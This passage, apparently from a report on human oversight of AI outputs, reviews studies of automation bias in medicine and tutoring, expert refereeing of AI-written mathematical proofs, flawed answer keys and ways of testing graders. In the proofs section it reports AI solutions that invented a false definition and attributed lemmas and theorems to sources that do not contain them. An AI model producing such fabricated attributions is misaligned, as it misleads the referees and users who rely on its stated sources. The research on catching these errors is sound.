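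Some trials report very low rates of automation bias, partly because their AI was seldom wrong. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists were led into error by adopting the AI's wrong answer in 12 of 5,264 readings, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those readings, so automation bias occurred in 10% of the readings where it was possible. Even 10% may be too low, because the pathologists would have got some of the 120 wrong on their own.

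### Radiologists who give the machine too little weight

A person can also lose accuracy by failing to use good advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists judged chest X-rays with and without an AI system's estimates of how likely various abnormalities were. Measured against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants.

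Seeing the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, although it moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Paying some of the radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference, so lack of effort was probably not the problem.

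To find out what went wrong, the researchers fitted this model:

log-odds after seeing the AI = *b* × (weight of the AI's evidence) + *d* × (radiologist's own log-odds)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that an abnormality is present to the probability that it is absent. The weight of the AI's evidence is the logarithm of how much more likely its prediction would be if the abnormality were present than if it were absent. For someone who combined the evidence perfectly, *b* and *d* would both equal 1. The radiologists' *b* was 0.26 and their *d* was 0.88, so they relied much less on the AI's evidence than on their own.

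Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an abnormality, and the AI gives a prediction that is nine times as likely if the abnormality is present as if it is absent. If this evidence is entirely new, the radiologist should raise the estimate to 69%. With the weights Agarwal and colleagues found, it would rise only to 34%.

Giving the AI too little weight wastes useful evidence, but cannot by itself make a radiologist less accurate, because the estimate still moves in the right direction. The harm came about because the radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own opinion, although both were based on the same X-ray.

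Suppose 10% of patients have a certain abnormality. A radiologist notices a shadow and estimates a 50% chance that the patient has it, while the AI estimates 30%. The AI's estimate already takes the shadow into account, so it should probably lower the radiologist's, although the radiologist may read it as confirmation because it is well above 10%. In the experiment, radiologists who saw AI predictions between 20% and 60% tended to raise their estimates when they should have lowered them. In 22.5% of assessments, accounting for the overlap between the AI's evidence and the radiologist's changed whether the prediction should raise or lower the radiologist's estimate. In those cases, seeing the prediction made the radiologists less accurate.

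Graders could make the same mistake with an automatic checker's score. If the grader and the checker have read the same confident paragraph, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who worked from different sources.

The radiologists had some reason to discount the AI, because it could not see the patients' clinical histories. But the researchers had told them how accurate it was and shown them 50 examples of its output, and only 16% of those who answered a survey afterwards thought it was inaccurate.

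About 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with the AI, and experience did not reliably predict which ones. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found that among radiologists with similar unaided accuracy, those with better calibration gained more. Less accurate radiologists also gained more, but some of that is expected, because anyone who was unlucky in the unaided test would tend to do better the next time.

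Because of these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that hospitals should usually leave a case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who hasn't seen its prediction. They caution that this result may not apply to generative AI. Their system gave probabilities for images rather than arguments a person could check.

### Tutors who override correct advice

In an experiment by Chen, Li and colleagues (*AI Knows Best?*, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited through Prolific judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. The researchers made the AI's verdict right on 80% of the items. The table shows how often people were wrong when they saw only this verdict and when they judged similar items without it.

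| Share of judgements that were wrong | Tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, verdict hidden | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| AI right, verdict shown | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| AI wrong, verdict hidden | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| AI wrong, verdict shown | 66.0% | 75.5% |

Both groups made more mistakes when the AI was wrong and fewer when it was right, but the verdict influenced the tutors less, so they overrode more correct verdicts and accepted fewer wrong ones. With the verdict alone, the tutors were right 70% of the time and the non-tutors 74%, a difference that could be due to chance, and neither group did as well as the AI.

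Out of 100 items, the tutors would catch about two more of the AI's errors than the non-tutors but wrongly override about six more of its correct verdicts. The tutors would therefore be better overseers only if accepting a wrong verdict was at least three times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

The tutors' scepticism doesn't seem to have come from greater skill, because they did no better than the non-tutors when neither group had the AI. They may have been more confident in their own judgement because the task was familiar. Their average age was 22, so few can have had long careers, and the experiment is weak evidence about how veteran professionals would behave.

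In this experiment, written explanations of the AI's verdicts made people more likely to follow it whether it was right or wrong. People also took longer to decide, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Highlighting the relevant words had no clear effect on how much they relied on the AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not solve the problem.

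### Noticing an error without acting on it

When a person's final answer matches a machine's wrong verdict, it is unclear whether they missed the mistake or noticed it and did nothing. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) distinguished between these cases. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos on a five-point scale for ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, stated how strongly they agreed with each score, and could revise their own.

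The researchers replaced some of the AI's scores with false ones and kept 26 of these errors for the analysis. They counted an error as caught if the expert rated their agreement with the score as 1 or 2 out of 5. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors overall. They caught 29% of those two points away from the AI's original score, 41% of those three points away and 55% of those four points away. They objected to 10% of the sound scores. By the standard formulas, these rates give a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about 0.7, so the experts could partly tell good scores from bad ones but were reluctant to object.

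Yet they rarely revised their own ratings. They changed 21% of them when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was sound.

This reluctance did little harm here, because the experts had already recorded their own ratings and could leave them unchanged when they noticed a false score. Of the revisions they made after seeing a planted error, 17% moved towards the false score, which is about 4% of all their ratings for those items. The same reluctance would be much more dangerous if the machine's score counted unless somebody changed it, since even errors that people had noticed could get through.

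Dong and colleagues excluded any planted error that could not be checked from the video itself, so experts would probably catch fewer errors that required specialist knowledge than they did errors in the study. One video placed DNA copying in the wrong phase of cell division. The AI system flagged this mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct.

On scores that the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's assessment. This improvement is uncertain because one researcher set the reference standard after reading the AI's comments. Measured against standards based only on the experts' first ratings, the improvement was 0.05 to 0.10 points. No group rated the videos twice without the AI, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

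Doctors sometimes classify a case correctly and still follow an AI's wrong advice when deciding on treatment. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes an experiment in which trainee radiologists saw wrong AI estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases that they had put in the correct BI-RADS category, they changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI. The reverse, a wrong category with the right plan, happened in only 4.3% of evaluations. A company that tests graders should therefore check both whether they notice a machine's error and whether they keep it out of their final decision.

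### Whether to judge before seeing the verdict

People who find it hard to ignore a machine's verdict might do better if they record their own judgement first. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample before seeing an AI's estimate. The important threshold was 25%, and in 67 of 560 assessments they moved their estimate across it to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a right answer in 38. Time pressure did not make them abandon right answers more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

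Judging first therefore did not prevent automation bias. Only 7% of all assessments went from right to wrong, but that total includes assessments in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the figure can't be compared directly with the rates in the mammography experiments.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison of the two orders. It randomly assigned 70 American doctors to see an AI's opinion on written cases either before or after giving their own. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average, and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw it first scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

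The AI scored close to 90% on its own, so doctors usually gained by following it. The trial therefore shows that people who judge first may hold on to their own weaker answers. It provides little evidence on whether judging first protects them when the AI is wrong.

To get the AI's opinion, doctors in the second group had to paste their own answers into the system along with the case. The researchers had instructed it to analyse the case independently, but the transcripts suggested that the doctors' answers influenced its analysis. A company that wants a separate opinion from the machine should not give it the grader's verdict beforehand.

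| Experiment | When people saw the verdict | What the design implies about judging first |
|---|---|---|
| Goulas and colleagues, teachers | With the work | Seeing a verdict at the start is risky, but nobody judged first |
| Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists | With the mammogram | The same |
| Chen and colleagues, tutors | With the item | Verdicts sway people both ways, but nobody judged the same item first |
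| AuntMinnie, screening readers | Six weeks after an unaided reading | A judgement made weeks earlier gives little protection |
| Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists | In some set-ups, after an unaided reading | Having judged alone does not teach people to combine the evidence properly |
| *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists | Straight after their own estimate | Some people still abandon right answers |
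| Dong and colleagues, teaching experts | After their own ratings | People mostly keep their ratings, whether the machine is right or wrong |
| Everett and colleagues, doctors | Before or after, at random | Judging first may have a cost when the machine is usually right |

The best test would randomly vary the order while using a machine that was often wrong, and none of these experiments did both. The timing is unsettled in radiology too. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, researchers are comparing AI support that appears as soon as a radiologist opens an examination with support that appears only on request.

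For now, graders whose job is to catch a machine's errors should probably record their own judgement before seeing its verdict, mainly because this produces a record of both. On items with known answers, a company could then count how often the verdict corrected a grader's mistake and how often it led a grader to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Without the grader's first judgement, the company could not tell automation bias from an error the grader would have made anyway.

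Seeing the AI's verdict afterwards may also help graders recognise which of their answers are doubtful. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), 11 radiologists and an AI model each judged scans with and without support from the other. Accuracy was 16 percentage points higher on high-confidence answers than on low-confidence ones without support, and 33 points higher with it.

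Judging before seeing the machine's judgement takes more time, and it may waste good advice if the machine is far more accurate than the grader. It also isn't always possible. A lawyer grading an AI-written brief can't do it, because the brief is itself the machine's judgement. But the lawyer could first list the precedents and arguments that a good brief would need, and a mathematician could attempt a problem before reading the model's solution. If an automatic checker has also scored the work, the company can hide that score until the grader has entered their own.

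## Experts grading professional and research-level work by AI

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers knew the right answer in advance, but a specialist who grades a new proof or a legal brief often has no answer key. Mathematicians have left the most detailed records of how people judge such work, because AI models began to produce many research-level proofs in 2026.

### Thirty referees and 39 solutions

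First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI on problems from their own research. In February 2026 they posted ten problems online and discussed the models' solutions informally. According to the Harvard Department of Mathematics' *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, they found some of the solutions almost impossible to check, so they brought in formal referees for the next round.

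*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes that round, held in June. Researchers contributed ten problems they had solved but not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. The organisers ran four AI systems on them: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses from academic teams. A harness is software that calls a model many times, for example to check and revise its own work. One harness produced no answer to one problem because of a technical fault, which left 39 solutions.

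Thirty specialists, three for each problem, met at Harvard for two days to grade the solutions. Each solution carried an animal's name so that its two or three referees did not know which system had written it. The referees gave the most weight to correctness and recommended one of four verdicts. The organisers read their reports and made the final decisions, which are counted in the table.

| Verdict | Meaning | Solutions |
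|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Only matters of style remain | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that would take significant work to repair | 3 |
| Reject | No clear way to save the approach | 19 |

Some referees were unsure where minor revisions ended and major ones began, so the organisers told them to call a revision minor if they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix the error without anyone reviewing the correction. A correct and comprehensible solution had to receive at least "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. Other professions could use the same test. A lawyer grading an AI-written brief, for example, could ask whether they would trust a colleague to repair a faulty argument without checking the repair themselves.

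Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, meaning they needed at most minor revisions, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Six of the nine solutions from ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, passed. ChatGPT and a harness from UCLA each passed on five of ten problems. Princeton's harness passed on one, after technical faults had corrupted part of its run. The organisers had picked problems that several leading models failed in 30-minute trials, so the failure rate is weak evidence about AI proofs in general.

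Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called grading AI solutions "kind of a painful, thankless task" in Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. The grading took only two days, while refereeing a typical proof takes half a year or more. Nobody planted errors in the solutions, so the exercise cannot show how many real errors the referees missed.

### Where the referees disagreed

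The referees largely agreed about which solutions failed. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, turned the referee reports into a test for automatic proof checkers. They left out Princeton's system, one of the four, because its proofs contained so many errors, and kept only the solutions on which the referees agreed, which left 13 flawed solutions and three correct ones. The organisers had failed exactly 13 solutions from the other three systems, so the referees seem to have been unanimous about each of those failures. The referees agreed less about the best solutions, and were unanimous on only three of the five that the organisers rated essentially flawless.

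The referees worked in the same place and could ask each other to clarify mathematical points, so their agreement was not fully independent. Agreeing that a proof fails is also easier than finding every error in it, as the BMJ's trial with planted errors showed.

Referees disagreed about whether one solution, about matroids (structures that generalise independence in algebra), needed major revisions or should be rejected. The proof relied on a claim that it presented as already known, but one of the two sources it cited proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a long time looking for a way to prove it. They had all seen the gap and were debating how much work it would take to fill, much as pathologists can see the same cells and classify them differently.

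A referee's verdict can also fail to reflect what that referee noticed. One referee gave a solution "minor revisions" and complained only about the wording. Another called the same solution "essentially flawless" but pointed out that its outline of the proof was misleading and perhaps false. The second referee let this pass because the argument didn't depend on the outline.

According to the organisers' summaries, several other faults were each reported by only one referee. In one rejected solution, a referee found that the model had invented a false definition of the central concept and cited a paper that predated the real definition. The other referee wrote only that the proof was wrong, and may or may not have noticed the false definition. A company that wants to know which errors its graders can find should ask them for a complete list of errors as well as a verdict.

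One referee's doubt turned out to be unnecessary. A step that seemed unclear followed immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks.

Specialist knowledge probably mattered most for errors like one in a solution to a problem about random processes. The solution treated a theorem as true for every starting point, but it holds only for "almost every" one, a technical phrase that allows exceptions. Those exceptions were the whole difficulty. All three referees rejected the solution, but Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have found the error hard to isolate.

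### Where the errors were

The referees repeatedly found that solutions explained routine steps in great detail and glossed over the hardest ones. One solution explained that (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1. Another covered easy material at length, then handled the crucial step in a vague paragraph that appealed to "standard arguments" and cited important books irrelevant to the claim. The most extreme example deduced the answer from a theorem that was essentially the problem itself, which it falsely attributed to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem.

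A grader should find the step that makes the problem difficult, check how the solution justifies it, and open any source cited there. Careful work elsewhere is little evidence that this step is right. A grader who starts at the beginning and checks every line with equal care may be tired, and already impressed by the solution, when they reach that step.

Finding that step takes knowledge of the subject, which is a strong reason to use specialists. The person who sets a task could also help by writing down where the difficulty lies. Before the test, First Proof's contributors described the main idea of their own proof and how long it had taken them. But graders should not insist on the expected idea. ProofCouncil's proof for the problem about random processes used a different approach from the human proof and established a stronger intermediate result, and all three referees rated it essentially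 flawless.

Routine steps also need checking. Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, and that three of them had to be withdrawn within days because of a sign error.

Different AI systems can also make the same error. On a problem about weighted sums of random events, ChatGPT and the UCLA harness relied on much the same pair of lemmas (intermediate results), and both attributed them to sources that do not seem to contain them. This is not surprising, since the UCLA harness runs on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. But *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), which compares human and AI proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements*, found similarities across different models too. AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to human proofs in the earlier results they cited. Agreement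 between two models therefore does not confirm to a grader that their argument is correct.

First Proof changed its grading for a third batch in October. Referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so they could penalise missing citations without implying that the mathematics was wrong (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026). Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and 0.5 or more counted as correct (*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, 2026). ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Yet a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative scores for exposition (First Proof, 2026). Referees of the best systems now have to look for rarer errors in proofs that are still hard to read.

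The negative scores were meant to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. Siege, a harness from Anthropic, withheld five answers, and three of the five it submitted were correct. Withholding doubtful answers saves referees' time but also hides any that are correct.

### Two examinations of OpenAI's results

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten mathematical results by an internal model. The model had also proved all ten in Lean, a proof-checking program. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments of these results. In the main results, they found no substantive error that further checking had confirmed.

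The assessments varied in number and depth. Three of the ten results had only one assessment each. One reviewer of another result recalculated its central constant but did not work through all the estimates behind it. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore distinguish between confirmed errors, gaps in a proof, omitted steps that a reader could supply, and parts that nobody checked deeply enough to judge. A company could ask graders to use similar categories, because "no errors found" may mean that the grader checked everything or hardly anything.

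They also describe a false alarm of their own. They had objected that one proof used a condition the wrong way round, but the software that extracted the text from a PDF had lost a bar above a symbol, which turned the probability of failing into the probability of succeeding. The altered formula made the objection plausible. Graders who read converted documents could make the same mistake, so they should check an objection against the original before recording an error.

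Two reviewers of another result found no errors, but one asked for minor revisions and the other for major ones, because several passages were too compressed to check. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to average the two recommendations, and they call the verification incomplete. The result also has a Lean proof, so the doubt is mainly about the written argument.

Later research can support a result without anyone re-reading its proof. One of the ten results was that a standard problem about grids of points is hard to solve even approximately. A mathematician named Song then proved a much stronger version, which implies OpenAI's theorem if the definitions match. Song's proof tests the conclusion but cannot show whether the original argument contains a mistake.

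In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) report that their automatic checker, OSVerify, found mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had overlooked in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Liu, who helped to develop the checker, says that the mistakes were nontrivial and that experts confirmed them, but that the papers' main conclusions survived revision.

These findings would be compatible even if they covered the same papers, because the error rate, as with missed cancers, depends on what the auditors count. Sienicki and Sienicki looked for errors that would undermine a main result, while OSVerify's developers counted mistakes that the authors could repair. A mathematician who wants to use a theorem may care only whether it is true. A company that trains a model on approved proofs should also care about the repairable mistakes, which the model could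 learn to repeat.

### Models that look for errors first

OSVerify separates finding an error from confirming one. One model splits a proof into smaller and smaller pieces and lists possible errors in each. A second model then decides whether each error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof.

The developers tested the idea behind this on First Proof solutions, deliberately using a fairly weak model. The area under the model's ROC curve was 0.68 when it judged whole solutions (0.5 is chance) and 0.90 when it judged specific suggested errors. The same may hold for people, in which case experts could spend their time confirming errors that a model has suggested. However, neither figure comes from human graders, and a grader who only considers suggestions will miss any error the model missed.

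Nie and colleagues also work out how much reading such a checker would save. Suppose a share p of solutions are correct, and the checker has a sensitivity s and a false alarm rate f. For each correct solution that gets past the checker, an expert has to read

1 + [(1 − p) × (1 − s)] ÷ [p × (1 − f)]

solutions on average. The table applies this to their results on First Proof problems, where they allowed a false alarm rate of up to 5%. It assumes that one solution in 20 is correct.

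| Checking before the expert reads anything | Wrong solutions rejected | Solutions read per correct one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20 |
| 16 separate verdicts on the whole solution | 36% | 13.8 |
| OSVerify | 58% | 9.4 |
| OSVerify with extra training | 62% | 8.5 |

Even the best version let through 38% of the wrong solutions, so most of the solutions experts read would still be wrong. The false alarm rate is also imprecise because the test included only 35 correct solutions, and a 5% limit allows the checker to reject only one of them.

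Repeating the same kind of check has limited value. Nie and colleagues found that collecting more verdicts on whole solutions soon stopped helping. Liu describes a draft number theory proof that he co-authored. Leading models checked it in 12 rounds and found no errors. OSVerify then found one that affected three places in the proof.

Barkallah and colleagues tried another approach, in which a model rewrites a proof as short, self-contained blocks and checks each one separately. The referees had identified 24 errors in the flawed First Proof solutions, and one run of this checker found 66% of them. Combining several runs raised the figure only to 71%. In the single run, 77% of the checker's objections matched an error in the referees' reports. The researchers counted the rest as false alarms, but some could point to real errors that two or three specialist referees missed.

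Strict checkers can reject sound work because they lack an expert's background knowledge. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested models on 21 proofs that experts had already judged, mostly from First Proof. A model that read each proof as a whole caught 8 of the 10 invalid ones. The two it missed presented false facts in a rigorous style. A version that had to justify every step caught all 10 but could not verify 3 of the 11 valid proofs. One of those three relied on a convention that every specialist in the area takes for granted, and the model lacked that knowledge.

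People want such help because there is so much work to check. The Ramanujan Challenge, a contest on formulas for mathematical constants, received 228 submissions containing 4,802 pages of proofs and more than a million lines of code. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, the organisers (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) compare the verdicts of three AI models with those of human reviewers, who rated each proof and each set of code as correct, partial or seriously flawed.

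| Share of AI verdicts that matched the human verdict | Written proofs | Code |
|---|---|---|
| AI model alone | 66% | 54% |
| AI model with summaries and automatic code checks | 63% | 63% |
| Always giving the most common human verdict | 39% | 54% |

On code, the models alone did no better than someone who gave every submission the same verdict. The extra material helped with code, but on written proofs it mainly made the models stricter, so they approved fewer flawed proofs but also rejected more sound ones. The human reviewers used AI summaries and OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, so their verdicts may be closer to the models' than independent verdicts would have been.

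### Checking what a formal statement means

A formal proof removes much of this work. Sorani and colleagues note that once Lean has accepted a proof, a person needs to inspect only the definitions, the axioms and the theorem statement. The code can be long. In September 2026, OpenAI released a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with about 230,000 lines of Lean code.

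But the formal statement may not match what the mathematician meant. For example, the formal version of a theorem about even numbers might mistakenly include the condition that the numbers are also odd. No such numbers exist, so Lean will correctly accept a proof of almost any conclusion about them. Real mismatches are usually harder to see. Liu reports a dispute over whether OpenAI's formal statement about the Navier–Stokes equations matched the informal one.

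Careful people make this kind of mistake fairly often. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into Lean by hand and had the translations reviewed. They then ran several AI audits, which revealed mistakes in 11 of the 50 (22%). In seven other cases, the journal article itself had omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The researchers confirmed the findings themselves. They also report that contributors to a public collection of 3,604 formal statements had merged 511 corrections of this kind by October 2026.

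This is unusually good evidence about human reviewers, because the audits found mistakes they had missed. The number found is only a minimum, since the audits may have missed some too. The sample is also small, and none of the reviewers was grading an AI model's work. If a model writes both the proof and the formal statement, the risk of missed mistakes could be greater, because Lean would also accept a proof of a slightly easier statement.

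Checking the formal statements can also take time. About 42% of the results that OpenAI released in October came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

### Wrong answers in an answer key

Even when graders have an answer key, it may contain mistakes by the experts who wrote and reviewed it. AI companies compare their models using Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions in many subjects. Specialists wrote the questions and others reviewed them, but the reviewers did not have to verify an answer's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes.

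In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions using its own software and outside experts. It estimated that published evidence directly contradicted 29% of the answers (±3.7 percentage points). One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Scientists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, and theory predicts that it is a solid.

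The exam's developers then ran their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% when one expert's disagreement was enough to flag a question. Part of the gap between the two audits may therefore come from how they counted errors.

Besides the short reviews, the way the developers selected questions also contributed to the errors. They accepted only questions that leading models got wrong, and a question with a wrong official answer passes that filter easily. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong official answer, and the models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 sound questions and leaves 190. If it keeps all 50 faulty ones, they make up 21% of the exam, up from 5%. A company that collects only the outputs on which a strong model and its graders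 disagree will likewise end up with a higher share of grading errors.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked all of Humanity's Last Exam. Experts judged each question and answer, and several models attempted every question eight times to show which official answers looked doubtful. Two more teams of experts proposed corrections to the flawed questions, and a final group chose between their proposals.

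| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 668 | 27% |
| Corrected | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The flaws the team recorded included unclear wording, faulty explanations and notation errors as well as wrong answers, so the figure of nearly three-quarters is not the share of answers that were wrong. The models' scores allow a rough estimate of the serious errors. Scores rose by 7 to 10 percentage points on the revised exam as a whole, and by 30 to 40 points on questions where the problem or the official answer had been wrong. If those questions account for the whole increase, they make up about a quarter of the exam.

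That estimate may be too high, because the experts saw the models' answers while making their decisions and could have moved some official answers towards them. After several rounds of review, experts still could not determine whether 689 questions, more than a quarter of the total, were valid, in some cases because they disagreed or lacked the necessary specialist knowledge.

Models' confidence could help experts decide which answers to re-check. Zhai and colleagues found that it was strongly associated with errors in the question or the official answer. A company with limited expert time could start with the questions where a usually reliable model is confident in an answer that differs from the official one.

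### How often professionals agree

Much professional work has no single right answer, so *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on tasks from many occupations, relies on experts' preferences. Experts in the relevant occupation saw a request, its reference files and two or more finished pieces of work, without knowing which came from a person and which from a model. They ranked the pieces and explained their choices. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, yet two experts agreed only 71% of the time.

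A simple calculation shows what 71% could mean. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, and each expert independently chooses it with probability q. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 71% then implies that q is about 82%, or that each expert is wrong nearly one time in five. The real error rate could be lower because some disagreement is a matter of taste, or higher if experts tend to make the same mistakes.

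OpenAI also trained an automatic grader to imitate the experts. It agreed with them 66% of the time, while they agreed with one another 71% of the time. Under the same assumptions, it would choose the right answer about 75% of the time, compared with 82% for an expert. The five-point gap in agreement matters more than it seems because two people choosing at random between two pieces of work would agree half the time.

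## Choosing, testing and combining reviewers

Even experts often disagree about a piece of work, so a company has to decide which graders to rely on and what to do when they differ. Breast screening programmes and airports have faced similar problems for years. They test people on known cases, set minimum workloads, hide test cases in ordinary work and have two people judge the same item. The evidence is much better for some of these measures than for others.

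### Tests on known cases

Everyone who reads screening mammograms in the UK must take part in PERFORMS, a scheme that tests them on cases with known outcomes. Twice a year, readers get a set of 60 cases with extra cancers that are hard to spot (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023, *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*).

An earlier study suggests that the scores reflect how people perform at work. *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores of 447 readers with three years of their ordinary screening results. Readers with high sensitivity in the clinic scored significantly better on the test than readers who had both low sensitivity and many false alarms. These are differences between group averages, so the scores could still be misleading for many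 individuals. A test score also doesn't give a person's miss rate at work, where errors are rarer and people tend to miss a larger share of them.

Beginners do worse on the test. In *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers* (Chen, 2016), 59 new readers correctly recalled 73% of the women who needed further tests, compared with 86% for 726 experienced readers. The new readers wrongly recalled slightly fewer healthy women (14% compared with 16%), although the text of the abstract reverses these two figures. The experienced readers were more willing to recall women, but they were also better at telling cancer from healthy tissue (the rates give a d′ of about 2.05, compared with 1.68 for the new readers). Like the fingerprint studies, this suggests that the first few years of practice matter more than later ones.

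It is less clear whether taking such tests improves anyone's performance. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* followed 41 readers and found that those with higher sensitivity on a test later improved more in the clinic (a correlation of 0.69), while those with higher specificity improved less (−0.53). The readers who improved may just have had a low threshold for flagging cancer. Because the study followed only people who took the test, it can't show whether the test caused any improvement.

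In 2021, PERFORMS offered an optional set of cases meant to teach readers what they did not need to recall. Among 317 readers who took the regular test before and after, the recall rate fell significantly. The lower rate is an improvement only if the readers did not miss more cancers. A company that teaches graders to stop flagging trivial faults should likewise check that they still catch the serious ones.

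### How many errors it takes to judge one person

A company could skip the test and count the errors each grader catches in ordinary work, but this is slow when errors are rare. Burnside, Lin and colleagues (2014), in *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance*, calculated how many mammograms it takes to judge one American radiologist. The median radiologist finds 4.4 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, and the lowest tenth find fewer than 2.4. A median radiologist must read 2,770 mammograms, and detect about 12 cancers, before an auditor can be 95% confident that their rate is above 2.4 per 1,000. An auditor needs only 120 mammograms to judge the recall rate, which is the share of patients called back for more tests.

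Burnside and colleagues then looked at three years of results from four radiologists at their own hospital. Seven of the 12 yearly results were too uncertain to classify, and two radiologists fell below the lower mark in at least one year. All four were clearly adequate over the three years combined. A manager who relied on yearly figures might have sent two competent radiologists for retraining.

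Planted errors make this much faster. To estimate a miss rate m to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, a tester needs about

(1.96 ÷ e)² × m × (1 − m)

planted errors. For a miss rate of 30% and a margin of 10 percentage points, that is 81. Halving the margin to 5 points takes about 323. If 2% of ordinary outputs are wrong, a grader would have to judge about 4,050 of them to meet 81 errors, and somebody would need to know the right answer to each. In a test where a third of the items are wrong, 243 items are enough.

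With ten planted errors, the margin of error around a 30% miss rate is about 28 percentage points, so short tests are good only for rejecting very weak candidates. To rank good candidates, a company needs a much longer test, with about 290 planted errors per grader for an 80% chance of telling one who misses 20% from one who misses 30%.

### Minimum workloads

Many countries require radiologists who read mammograms to meet a minimum workload instead of a minimum score. *A machine learning model based on readers’ characteristics to predict their performances* lists minimums of 960 mammograms every two years in the United States, 2,000 a year in Australia and 5,000 a year in European countries. It cites eight studies that found no link between a radiologist's workload and sensitivity, five that found a positive link and one that found a curved relationship.

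Too heavy a workload may also make reviewers less accurate. *A survey by the European Society of Breast Imaging on radiologists’ preferences* describes a Norwegian study in which radiologists did best when they read between 4,000 and 10,000 mammograms a year. Sensitivity declined above 10,000, possibly because of fatigue and time pressure.

A better argument for a minimum is that it produces enough cases to judge each person. England's minimum of 5,000 a year is well above the 2,770 that Burnside and colleagues calculated are needed. Someone working at the American minimum would take almost six years to reach that number. Graders can easily judge thousands of outputs a year, but the company can't tell how good they are unless some of those outputs have known answers.

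### Planted cases in live work

Airports hide known cases in ordinary work with threat image projection, which adds pre-recorded images of guns, knives or bombs to X-ray images of passengers' bags. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, the system makes threats appear more often, gives security officers feedback they would otherwise almost never get, and measures their performance. In the United States, officers whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

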